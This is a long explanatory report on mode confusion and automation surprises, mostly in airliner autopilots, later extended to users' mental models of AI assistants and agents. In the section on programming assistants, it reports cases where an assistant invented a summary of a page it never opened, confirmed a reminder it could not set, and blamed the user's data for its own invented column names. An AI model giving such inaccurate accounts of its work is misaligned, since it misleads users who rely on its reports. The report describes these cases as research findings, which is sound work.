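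The analysis starts with the losses to prevent, such as a crash, and a diagram of who or what controls the system. Thomas (2018) draws the basic loop, in which a controller (a person or a computer) acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The feedback and other information shape the controller's beliefs, which guide its next action. A pilot's control actions include switching the autopilot on or off, choosing its modes and setting its targets.

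Analysts then work through the loop:

1. List every control action.
2. Ask when each would be unsafe. An action can be dangerous if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for the wrong length of time.
3. For each unsafe case, ask what the controller could believe that would make the choice seem right.
4. Trace that belief back to feedback that was missing, late or misleading, or to other causes such as training.
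5. Write a requirement that removes the cause.

Bishop and colleagues tailored this process to mode confusion in systems that people and automation control together. They use the Boeing 777's autopilot system to show how analysts can identify inappropriate feedback and prevent the confusion it causes.

The crash of a 777 at San Francisco illustrates the reasoning. Adding thrust is a control action, and omitting it is unsafe when the aircraft is close to its minimum speed. A pilot might omit it because he believes the autothrottle will maintain speed, and the label "HOLD" is consistent with that belief. A requirement could therefore be that the system clearly indicate when the autothrottle will not prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly.

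Before the crash, an analyst would have had to think of that belief among many others. Two teams could list different beliefs, and neither could prove its list complete. A team could easily have missed the third surprise that Murphi found in the repaired MD-88 autopilot, which depended on pressing one button twice at particular moments.

STPA's main advantages are its breadth and how early it can be used. Bishop and colleagues point out that the components it examines may include organisations and safety culture as well as people and software. Thomas notes that engineers can use it before they have a simulator or a detailed model, when changing the requirements is still fairly cheap.

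Because the analysis starts from the loss, it can also lead to remedies that work even if the operator's belief stays wrong. Thomas describes the gear selector of the Audi A8, which returns to the same position after each use, so its position doesn't show the selected gear. A driver might get out mistakenly thinking the car is in park, but the software applies the parking brake automatically.

### Combining a search with a simulation

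An aircraft's speed and altitude change continuously, and models that include such variables are difficult to search exhaustively. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) puts the limit at about half a dozen continuous variables. A simulator can handle many more, but runs only one sequence of events at a time.

*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to study an incident on 24 September 1994, when Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 from Bucharest, climbed unexpectedly while approaching Paris Orly. The autopilot's speed protection changed mode if the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed during a descent. If the target altitude on the panel was above the aircraft, the new mode was a climb. Extending the flaps lowered the maximum speed,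 so this could trigger the change even if the aircraft had not sped up.

*Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions* (Rushby, 2016) describes a search for this surprise using the similar logic of the A320. In the minimal mental model, the pilot intends to climb, descend or stay level, and expects the aircraft to do so. The aircraft model replaces the equations of flight with loose rules, for example that an aircraft with its nose up does not lose altitude. The checker looks for any sequence in which the aircraft climbs markedly while the pilot intends to descend.

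Its first result was physically impossible. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in a single step and later fell to zero while the aircraft was still flying. Rushby added rules that limited how quickly speed could change and tied altitude more closely to the angle of the nose. The next result was more realistic:

1. The aircraft is at 3,000 feet with an airspeed of 200, and the target altitude is 3,291 feet.
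2. The pilots select a descent.
3. They extend the flaps, which lowers the maximum speed from 400 to 180.
4. The aircraft is now too fast, so the automation switches to a climb towards 3,291 feet.

Some numbers were still implausible. For example, in the last step the aircraft gained about 300 feet with its nose barely raised. Rushby therefore treats such a result as a scenario to try in a more accurate simulation. Gelman and Feigh reproduced this one in their simulation.

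*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014) reports that the search and the simulation both found the Tarom surprise, but that the simulation also found others arising from the same logic. An exhaustive search covers only the behaviour in the model and the property the analyst states. The version Rushby describes looked for one kind of surprise in sequences of up to 20 steps.

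Airbus changed the speed protection because of this and similar incidents. The researchers knew what had happened to Flight 381 when they built their models, so the case shows that the combined method can rediscover a real automation surprise, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

### Scale, industrial use and tests with operators

Formal analysis can now handle parts of large systems in service. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues studied the ground system that Brazil had used for more than 15 years to test and prepare a satellite launcher. It has six subsystems, each with its own workstation, and its functional requirements fill 250 pages. The researchers modelled the graphical interfaces of two subsystems from the operations manual. They proved that the modelled interface gave certain kinds of feedback,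 and found that the manual omitted some information. Their model covered the interface broadly but in fairly little detail, concentrating on how operators move between displays and what each display shows.

Industrial engineers have used model checking routinely, though mainly to find design errors. In one avionics project described by Cofer, Whalen and Miller, product engineers eventually rechecked the design after every change, and the project team found and corrected 98 errors in early design models. This is strong evidence that the tools can fit into commercial development, but weaker evidence about mode confusion.

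There is much less evidence that real operators experience the confusions these methods predict. The searches of the MD-88 and Airbus logic reproduced incidents the analysts already knew about, and Feary's test of predictions on new users had mixed results. Bolton's applications and the Tarom study used only modelled operators. A stronger test would put pilots in a situation where a search had predicted a confusion they did not know about, and compare their errors with those of pilots using a corrected design.

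Sebok and Wickens (2017) attempted this kind of validation for other models of people working with automation. In *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, they built theories about operators into design tools and assessed how well the models predicted operator performance. Formal analyses need similar data because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, an invalid model can show problems that the real system does not have and miss real ones.

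Task models also leave out much of what makes operators lose track. Bolton's second method allows slips of attention but does not make them more likely when the operator is busy. The procedure does not change with practice, so the model cannot show a new user gradually learning an awkward rule or an experienced one forgetting it. An STPA team can list workload or poor training as a cause of a wrong belief, but the method does not measure how strong the effect would be.

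Bolton identifies two further gaps in the task language. It could not represent an operator interrupting one activity for a more urgent one and resuming it later, which drivers and pilots do constantly. The language allowed for several operators, but its applications had included only one, and it could not represent people talking to each other directly, as the captain and first officer did at Nagoya.

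## Redesign, better displays, training and certification rules

When an analysis or an incident reveals a likely mode confusion, designers and airlines can change the mode logic, the display, or what operators know and do. On MD-80 family aircraft, including the MD-88, pilots could lose an altitude capture by changing their rate of climb. Each kind of remedy would leave pilots with a different amount of work.

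| What changes | Possible remedy | What the pilot still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mode logic | Keep the capture armed when the rate of climb changes | Nothing extra |
| Display | Show whether the aircraft will level off | Look at the display and correct the problem |
| Operator | Re-arm the capture after each change in the rate of climb | Remember the step every time |

Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, report that the actual remedy was an extra step in the procedure for changing altitude. Procedures are quick and cheap to change. Changing the displays of aircraft in service is expensive, so manufacturers seldom do it, and Vakil and Hansman expected new mode logic to appear only in new aircraft. Changing the logic can also create a new surprise, as the first repair to the MD-88 model did.

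### When training can work

Training works best when the rule is simple and pilots can see whether its conditions hold. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes a first officer who wanted to slow down at the end of a descent. He pressed the speed button on the autopilot panel five times with no effect. The Boeing 747-400's manual lists flight level change, go-around and vertical navigation as the modes in which this button is inactive.

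Pilots don't have to memorise that whole list, because most of it follows from one rule: the autothrottle controls speed unless the aircraft's pitch is already controlling it, in which case the autothrottle sets thrust. The speed button sets the autothrottle to control speed, so it cannot work in flight level change or go-around mode, where pitch controls speed. Vertical navigation has its own automatic speed control. The rule has only one exception, in the last 25 feet of an automatic landing, and the mode annunciator shows which pitch mode is active. Hutchins found that the training materials never stated the rule.

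Such a lesson might have helped the Asiana captain at San Francisco, whose display correctly showed "HOLD". Hutchins also suggests that trainees struggle to call out mode changes because they do not know what the labels mean for the flight.

Training is less practical when there are many rules. Aviation Today describes a study that found 289 rules for changes between the MD-11's vertical modes. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them. Training also cannot teach pilots to predict a result that depends on something they cannot find out, such as the altitude at which a capture began.

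Even a simple rule with visible conditions may be hard to apply in time. On the A320, the autothrottle stays engaged if the pilot starts a go-around above 100 feet but disengages if the go-around starts lower, and the thrust levers then command full thrust. In a simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods, only one of 18 pilots flew a go-around from below 100 feet without exceeding the speed limit for the flaps, and he did so by switching off all the automation.

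Some airlines have responded to difficult modes by avoiding them. Hutchins reports that United Airlines did not teach vertical navigation at its training centre and expected pilots to learn it on ordinary flights. Southwest fitted metal covers over the switches for vertical and lateral navigation on its 737s. Covering a switch prevents confusion about the mode it controls, but also deprives the crew of a function the airline has paid for.

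Another weakness of procedures and warnings is that airlines usually write them after something has gone wrong. Airbus's first response to the unexpected climb at Orly was a bulletin telling pilots to observe the flap speed limits carefully. Vakil and Hansman suggest that airlines could act earlier by using flight recorder data to find modes that pilots rarely enter, then having crews practise the critical ones in simulators, much as they already practise engine failures.

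### Showing what the automation will do

Hutchins designed an interface to make the rule about pitch and thrust visible. It would replace the buttons of the autopilot panel with a touch screen that shows the modes as icons. An icon's shape shows whether it stands for pitch or thrust, and its position shows what pitch or thrust is controlling. A pitch icon beside the airspeed scale means that pitch is controlling speed, while one beside the altitude scale means that it is controlling the flight path. Engaged modes are green, armed modes are white, and modes the pilot could select are blue. The screen leaves out unavailable modes, so a pilot could not repeatedly press a button that does nothing.

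The interface also requires pilots to look at a target before selecting it. In a simulator session that Hutchins describes, a crew turned more than 90 degrees after takeoff and then engaged heading select mode. The marker for the selected heading still pointed along the runway, out of sight behind the aircraft, so the aircraft kept turning until the crew moved the marker to the front. In Hutchins's design, the pilot selects this mode by touching the marker, so the pilot has to find it first.

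Hutchins planned to compare the interface with a standard 747-400 cockpit, using airline pilots in simulators. The simulators went out of service in late 1995 and the grant ended before they returned, so nobody ran the comparison or tested his predictions of fewer errors and shorter training. He acknowledged that the screen looked busy and that pilots might touch the wrong icon in turbulence.

Vakil and Hansman tested a new display with pilots. It resembles the moving map in a modern cockpit but shows the flight from the side. A line shows the aircraft's predicted path, and labels above it show which modes the automation will enter and where. Eight airline pilots watched simulated flights while an experimenter operated the automation. The pilots pressed a button and spoke up whenever something seemed wrong.

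In one scenario, the aircraft descended so fast that its overspeed protection took over, and it could not meet an altitude restriction. With the new display, pilots foresaw the problem 40 seconds sooner on average, a difference significant at the 95% level. In another scenario, a ground transmitter failed and the autopilot reverted to vertical speed mode. Pilots reacted 17 seconds sooner with the display, but this difference was significant only at the 80% level, so chance is a much more plausible explanation than in the first scenario. Across all the scenarios, pilots also understood the mode problems better with the display, a difference significant at the 90% level.

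The first result is good evidence that a picture of the predicted path helps pilots anticipate a mode change. It does not show how often a busy crew would look at the picture, because these pilots were not flying and knew to watch for problems. There are few other experiments of this kind. In the earlier study that Feary cites, a display matched to the autopilot's behaviour also improved pilots' predictions.

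### Writing the pilot's description first

Manufacturers usually write the training material to explain software they have already designed. Vakil and Hansman proposed reversing the order, in what they call the Operator Directed Process:

1. Engineers work out what the automation must do on real flights.
2. With pilots and other experts, they write a description of the automation that explains every behaviour a pilot needs to know about, including in emergencies.
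3. They write the training material and procedures from this description.
4. They derive the software specification from the training material.
5. Regulators certify the finished system against the description and the training material, as well as checking the software against its specification.

If the engineers cannot build what the training material describes, they have to change the description first and then revise everything that follows from it. An awkward exception in the software therefore shows up early as an extra paragraph pilots would have to learn, and the engineers might simplify the function or leave it out. Joshi and colleagues had to reconstruct the flight director switch's effects from a finished specification, whereas this process would start with a rule a pilot could use.

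Vakil and Hansman tried an early version of the process on a hospital billing tool, which replaced paper cards with a handheld computer. Eleven physicians used the tool for two weeks. All of them said one ten-minute training session was enough, and about 90% found the tool easy to use. Vakil and Hansman did not compare it with a tool designed in the usual way, and it has nothing like an autopilot's automatic mode changes. The trial shows that a small team can follow the process, but it is very weak evidence that the process would prevent mode confusion in a cockpit.

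In the trial, programmers regularly came across unusual situations that the description did not cover, and had to ask an expert what should happen. If each programmer decided these cases alone, the inconsistencies that the process is meant to prevent could return.

Other designers have tried to build automation around the way pilots already think. Victor Riley led a team at the avionics company Honeywell that replaced modes with commands resembling air traffic control instructions. To obey an instruction to cross a point above 23,000 feet, for example, the pilot presses "CROSS" and enters the point and then the altitude. Riley reports in Aviation Today that ten pilots planned and changed routes with this system in about half the time they needed with a graphical planning tool. One pilot could not finish the tasks with the graphical tool. The test suggests that the commands are easy to use,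 but it did not measure how often the aircraft surprised pilots.

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a completely new design that Boeing has also worked on. It has seven modes for everything from taxiing to landing, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner, and it uses labels such as "CLIMB" that describe the flight path. Boeing presented the design at conferences, but Rosenkrans reports no measurements of pilots' errors with it.

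### The 1996 and 2013 reviews

The FAA launched a study of cockpit automation because of the Nagoya crash and other accidents and incidents (FAA 1996). NASA, European regulators and American universities took part. According to the journalist David Learmount, the review discussed 24 accidents or serious incidents, 13 of them involving Airbus aircraft. In the Airbus cases, the most common mode confusion was between vertical speed and flight path angle, as at Strasbourg. The reviewers picked the cases to illustrate problems with automation, so these figures cannot be used to compare manufacturers' safety records.

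The reviewers found no single solution and called for changes in design, training and regulation together. They also recognised that economic pressures discourage a safety improvement unless it is strongly linked to an accident. Kathy Abbott, who co-chaired the review, said that most pilots learned to handle the automation mainly on the job and took about a year to become competent.

Seventeen years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, with members from government, industry and universities, updated the review. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) credits automation with a large contribution to safety, but also finds that "autoflight mode confusion errors continue to occur". It adds that training time, methods and content might not give crews the knowledge they need, and that features added to older aircraft had made some cockpits more confusing.

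For the near term, the group recommended better training and procedures. In the longer term, it wanted designers to reduce the number and complexity of modes from the pilot's perspective and give better feedback about mode changes. This order reflects how quickly each remedy can reach aircraft in service. It does not imply that training works better, since the group had just questioned whether existing training was sufficient.

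ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, later took up the group's findings in *Flight Path Management Philosophy, Policy, and Procedures*, which also concerns how airlines and crews use the automation. Changes to the design itself depend more on certification.

### What certification rules require

A certification requirement can itself be faulty. In most autopilot modes on the A300-600, a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by pushing hard on the control column. Learmount explains that European regulators had ruled this out for go-around mode because they did not want pilots to interfere with an automatic go-around in near-zero visibility. The aircraft in the Nagoya accident met that requirement, and the regulators dropped it in March 1996 because of the accident.

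The current American rule for flight guidance systems, 25.1329, covers autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust. Rosenkrans notes that its 2006 amendment was the first since 1964, and that American and European regulators agreed on matching versions. The guidance draws manufacturers' attention to past sources of confusion, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike. It also recommends an alert when the autopilot is having difficulty, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects, which some specialists call "bark before bite".

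When an armed mode takes control, the guidance suggests drawing attention to the new label, for example by boxing or flashing it for ten seconds. The A320 at Strasbourg already boxed new labels for that long. Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites found that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box highlighted them. A manufacturer could follow this suggestion and pilots could still miss many changes.

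Rule 25.1302, on equipment that flight crews use, is more relevant to the idea of a requirements fault. The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires any equipment behaviour that matters to the crew's tasks to be "predictable and unambiguous". The crew must also be able to intervene, and the equipment must, "to the extent practicable", help them manage their errors.

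The guidance for this rule, the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), explains that a qualified crew should "know what the system is doing and why", though they need not know all its internal logic. Several of its recommendations address problems that Leveson, Joshi and others had identified:

- Displays should show what the automation is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next.
- If the system rejects an input that matters for safety, it should clearly indicate this.
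- The action that arms or cancels a mode should not depend on the current mode.
- Pilots should clearly understand whether they are setting a vertical speed or a flight path angle.

The rule gives regulators a basis for treating unpredictable behaviour as a fault even when the software meets its specification. But it applies to crews who are qualified and trained on the equipment, so a manufacturer could argue that an odd exception is predictable because pilots learn about it. The guidance also calls for simple designs, which limits that argument. The requirement to help crews manage errors applies only "to the extent practicable", which allows the FAA to consider cost there.

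#### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The manufacturer first describes what each system is for and what the crew will do with it, in about as much detail as a pilot's handbook. A claim that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague. The manufacturer must then show that the system's controls, displays and behaviour support those tasks. This resembles the start of Vakil and Hansman's process, except that the manufacturer doesn't have to write the description before designing the software.

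Analysis can be part of the evidence if the manufacturer explains it thoroughly, but a new way of managing displayed information also needs tests in a simulator or in flight. The text of 25.1302 does not prescribe a method, so model checking and theorem proving are allowed but not required. An exhaustive search could support a claim that behaviour is unambiguous, but regulators would still need evidence that pilots notice and understand that behaviour.

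Vakil and Hansman complained in 2000 that regulators evaluated human factors mainly during flight tests, when a design was nearly final and changes were expensive. Manufacturers then wrote procedures to compensate. The 2013 group found more human factors expertise in design teams, but some companies still called in specialists to deal with problems discovered late.

#### The position in 2026

As of August 2026, the American text of 25.1302 had not changed since its adoption in May 2013. The Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* explains that the rule was also meant to remove differences between regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a rule with the same number, which appears in its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The FAA considers the two rules equivalent in effect, despite different wording about deliberate misconduct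 by crews.

The FAA revised its guidance on flight guidance systems in 2016 and presents it as "an acceptable means" of compliance, so a manufacturer may propose a different one. Section 25.1302 applies to companies seeking approval for a design, so it does not by itself require airlines to replace confusing autopilots already in service.

### The case against wholesale redesign

A new set of modes would require retraining and would probably cause new errors for a time. Pilots also move between aircraft types, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warns that differences between cockpits lengthen training and lead pilots to carry habits over to aircraft where those habits do not work. If one manufacturer adopted a simpler design, its cockpits would at first differ even more from other manufacturers'. The group thought that standardising existing equipment might be unrealistic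 and that complete standardisation could hold back new technology.

The benefits are also hard to demonstrate. Commercial aviation's accident rate was the lowest it had ever been when the group reported, which made the cost of further safety changes hard to justify. This is a reasonable objection to replacing the autopilots of a whole fleet at once, but a weaker one for a new aircraft, whose manufacturer has to design a cockpit and train pilots anyway.

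Removing a mode may also remove something useful. The 747-400 has a rarely used attitude mode, which engages if a pilot turns on a flight director while the aircraft is banking more than five degrees and no other guidance has been on. It guides the pilot to continue what the aircraft was already doing. A designer who deleted the mode to shorten the list of modes would have to decide what guidance a pilot should receive in the middle of a turn. Companies that later modify an aircraft face a similar problem, because manufacturers often do not record the reasons for their designs. Vakil and Hansman thought the pilot's description could preserve those reasons.

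Hutchins argued that a system can be simplified without removing functions. The 747-400's lateral, vertical and autothrottle modes could in theory combine in 315 ways, but only about 60 combinations occur, and the rule about pitch and thrust explains much of the pattern. A better interface could show pilots that pattern. This would preserve useful modes, but pilots would still need retraining, and any hidden exceptions in the aircraft's logic would remain.

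## What users of AI assistants wrongly expect

Rule 25.1302 applies to crews who have trained on the equipment, but most people start using an AI assistant without any training and work out what it does from the chat window and similar products. An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT that responds to requests in ordinary language. Its replies come from a large language model, software that generates text using patterns from a vast collection of writing. The company offering the assistant decides which tools to connect to the model, such as web search or code execution.

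### Three kinds of error

A capability error is a wrong belief about what the assistant can do, such as expecting a text-only assistant to draw. This is not mode confusion, because no setting would let the assistant draw. A driver who expects cruise control to steer the car makes a similar mistake.

A behaviour error is a wrong prediction about what the assistant will do with a request it can handle. For example, a user might expect the assistant to look something up when it instead answers from the model's training data. The result is an automation surprise. It is also mode confusion if a mode determines the behaviour, because a user who knew the mode and its rules could have predicted what the assistant did.

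A configuration error is a wrong belief about the assistant's current setup, such as which model is answering or whether web search is on. This is the closest match to mode confusion, since the same request can have different results under different settings, just as the cordless phone's button did different things in different modes. For example, a request to summarise a linked page can return a summary of that page when web search is on, but may return an invented one when it is off.

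Users can also underestimate what an assistant can do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in ".gitignore", a list of files to leave out of a project's recorded history. The agent may read them and send sensitive data to an outside company.

### Programmers who assumed missing abilities

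In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched for mistaken expectations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The assistant in these conversations used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its published code shows that it could not open web pages, run programs, accept files or remember earlier conversations, so when a user's request depended on one of these abilities, the researchers knew the assistant lacked it.

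The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models picked out likely cases, and at least one researcher read each of them. After the researchers removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations remained. In 450 of these, the user assumed an ability that the assistant lacked.

| What the user assumed the assistant could do | Conversations | Conversations with an explicit refusal | Users who assumed it again in another conversation |
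|---|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 63% | 0% |

Four rarer assumptions, such as that the assistant remembered an earlier conversation, appeared in five to eight conversations each.

Nobody who asked for an image or other non-text output did so again in a later conversation, but 18% of those who expected the assistant to read web pages repeated the mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users learn from failures they can see. A text-only assistant can hardly fake a picture, but it can write a plausible summary of a page it has not opened. One user linked to some documentation and received "key points from the linked website" that described a different method. Another asked for a reminder in two days, and the assistant confirmed it although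 it had no way to set one.

The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. Users who received a plain refusal may have stopped using the assistant, and would then not appear in the log again, whatever they believed. The researchers also identified users by internet address, which several people can share. For every row except web pages, they excluded users who seemed content to receive a program instead of the result itself, which probably raised the share of refusals.

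Some replies made the mistake harder to find. A user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave only a link to it. The assistant's program referred to columns named "Month", "Day" and "Hour", which did not exist. When the user reported the error, the assistant told them to check the dataset.

Five users typed something like "clear" to reset the conversation. They had in effect made a mode error, acting as if WildChat's assistant had a command mode like the text editors Norman described. It had none, and it treated "clear" as part of the conversation. In one case the reply began "Understood!", so the user could not tell whether the earlier messages would still affect later replies.

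O'Brien and colleagues call all these cases "potential" misconceptions because a log does not record what users believed. Some may have been testing the assistant, and others had probably pasted in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts it could do. The screening missed an unknown number of cases, so 450 out of 11,429 is a lower limit on how often users made these assumptions.

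Many of the assumptions did no harm. The model could often give the correct output of a short teaching exercise without running the code. It also produced working column names for a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, probably because the dataset was common in its training data. In these cases the user had a wrong mental model but made a correct prediction. That success gives the user no reason to doubt the mental model, which may fail on a longer program or an obscure dataset.

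In WildChat, these were capability errors because the assistant had no setting that would have let it open a link. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that such abilities belong to the deployed assistant, not the underlying model. OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python with GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default. Someone who had used that tool and then asked WildChat's assistant to run a program might have understood GPT-4 quite well but been wrong about how WildChat had configured it.

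The study's data predate today's assistants, many of which can search the web and run code, so users are now more likely to be wrong about whether a particular assistant has these tools switched on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using icons or a standard specification sheet to show which tools are on and which common features are missing. Asking the assistant is less reliable, because some replies in the log affirmed abilities the assistant did not have.

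### Newcomers to AI agents

An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal, so a user's wrong prediction can have worse consequences than a useless reply. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator and a rival agent, Manus. Both could operate a web browser and let the user take control of it. Most participants used chatbots regularly, but none had used an agent before. In one-hour sessions, they described their thoughts while attempting two assignments chosen from three types: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

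Many participants were unsure how much detail to put in their first request or how much work it would trigger. Shome and colleagues call this hesitant way of giving instructions "prompt gambling". Some gave only the first step and planned to add the others later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed requests because they thought the first one had to be perfect. These participants knew they could not predict the agent's behaviour and tried to guard against surprises.

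The clearest case of mode confusion was about who was in control. While making slides, Operator prompted users to press "Take Over", sign in to Google Slides and then return control. One participant took this as a request to make the slides themselves and complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". They had noticed the change of control but misunderstood its purpose. The captain at Nagoya likewise recognised go-around mode but misjudged what the autopilot would do in it.

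Manus accepted new instructions while it was working. Some participants missed the message explaining this, and others held back in case a new instruction made the agent lose its progress. This is also a mode question, because the same instruction could have different effects depending on whether the agent was idle or working.

Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Many did not realise that it had failed, or blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, much as some pilots blame themselves after an autopilot surprise.

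Most participants still completed their assignments and liked the agents. Average usability ratings for each combination of task and agent ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100. Some participants also learned quickly. One had expected to supply the source material for the slides but found that the agent did the research. Another came to treat the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant". However, Shome and colleagues found these improved mental models incomplete and specific to the task.

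The good results may be partly due to novelty and to the choice of tasks, which the researchers had checked were simple and feasible. An hour is too short to show which misunderstandings would disappear with practice. Findings about one agent might not apply to another, since participants rated Operator higher for planning holidays and Manus higher for making slides.

### Does an explanation help?

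Airlines often respond to mode confusion with more training, and a software company could similarly explain how its assistant works. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an explanation helps people oversee an AI writing tool. They asked 48 people who knew little about these tools to write a job cover letter. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggestions for continuing the text. The researchers put a spelling or grammatical error in two of every five suggestions.

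Half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the tool. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the tool generated and filtered suggestions. Rismani and colleagues expected the fuller explanation to lead to better letters with fewer errors.

Participants who watched the longer video understood the tool better, according to a short quiz, and rated it easier to use. But their letters contained more errors for their length, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool may have made participants trust it too much.

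The study is only weak evidence that explanations reduce oversight. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, and the researchers rated their letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group with the short video and 42% of the other group, although a further test found no significant effect of native language on accepting errors. In an eight-person pilot study, the difference was in the opposite direction, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who received the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the rest.

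Still, the main experiment does not support the idea that a fuller explanation helps people catch mistakes. One possible reason is that the extra material covered where suggestions came from, which would not help a writer identify which of the five contained an error. Hutchins's rule for the Boeing 747-400 was more useful in this respect, because pilots could learn from it when a particular button would do nothing. The writing tool also had no modes to confuse. Most participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors, so the problem was in checking them.

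These results are difficult to combine with those of the other two studies. O'Brien and colleagues inferred beliefs from written requests, Shome and colleagues listened to people thinking aloud, and Rismani and colleagues used a quiz. Sanchez and colleagues warn that such methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Variation between runs and similar questions

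Pilots can learn an awkward rule because the autopilot follows it every time. Degani and Heymann's method for testing displays also depends on this consistency. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this variation with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four. Questions within a group differ in details such as names or layout but have the same task and difficulty. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times.

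On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues estimated that, if asked each of four versions of a question four times, these models would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average.

Small differences between models grow when one failure makes the whole set count as failed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure. A user who tried each model a few times would probably not notice the difference.

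About half of the failures on the stricter measure came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions it only sometimes answered correctly. Users would find it hard to learn even from the consistent failures, because these rarely extended to similar questions. Among the 12 best models, most question groups with any failures had them on only one of the four versions. In one spatial reasoning group, 78 of 108 attempts at one version failed, compared with 11 failures on the other three versions combined.

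How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how well an assistant will do it. The people who tested the questions were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the models tended to do worse where people did better. A user who judges an assistant as they would a colleague could easily trust it with the wrong tasks.

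These figures overstate the inconsistency users are likely to see. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure on text-only questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the whole test, so people who use the best models for simple written questions may rarely see an inconsistent answer.

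An unpredictable wrong answer can surprise a user, but it is not mode confusion, because the user had no mode to check. Someone who expects that any answer might be wrong is not confused under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, but still has to check every answer that matters.

### Differences between products

Assistants also differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

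rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15. Its rate is 15 wrong answers out of the 30 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. The measure leaves out correct answers, so a model can answer most questions correctly and still have a high rate.

Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which means that when Argon cannot answer a question correctly, it nearly always declines or gives a partial answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The figures are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed, replaced and revised some questions in October. Even so, someone used to Argon would be making a behaviour error if they took every definite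 answer from GPT-6 Astra as fact.

An update can have a similar effect on a user who stays with one company. GPT-6 Astra brought OpenAI's rate down from 92% to 51%. A user who had learned to distrust the earlier model's answers would have been too suspicious of the new one.

AI assistants also differ in how often they signal doubt when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to examine wrong answers and found that Anthropic's models had expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of them, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A user who had learned to look for such signs in one product could miss most of the errors in another. The researchers did not examine correct answers, so it is unclear whether answers that express doubt are more likely to be wrong.

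Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. Raising it from low to its highest level increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure from 35% to 68%, but changed Gemini 4 Neon's by only about one point. This setting works much like a mode, unlike random variation, and a user who is wrong about it makes a configuration error. A label could show which level is active, but the user would still need to know how much difference the level makes in that product.

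## Hidden states and permission settings in AI agents

An AI assistant's effort setting affects the quality of its answers. Modes also include the settings that determine what an AI agent may do to a user's files, accounts or money, and whether it asks first.

### Permission settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has six permission settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the agent can do in each without asking the user.

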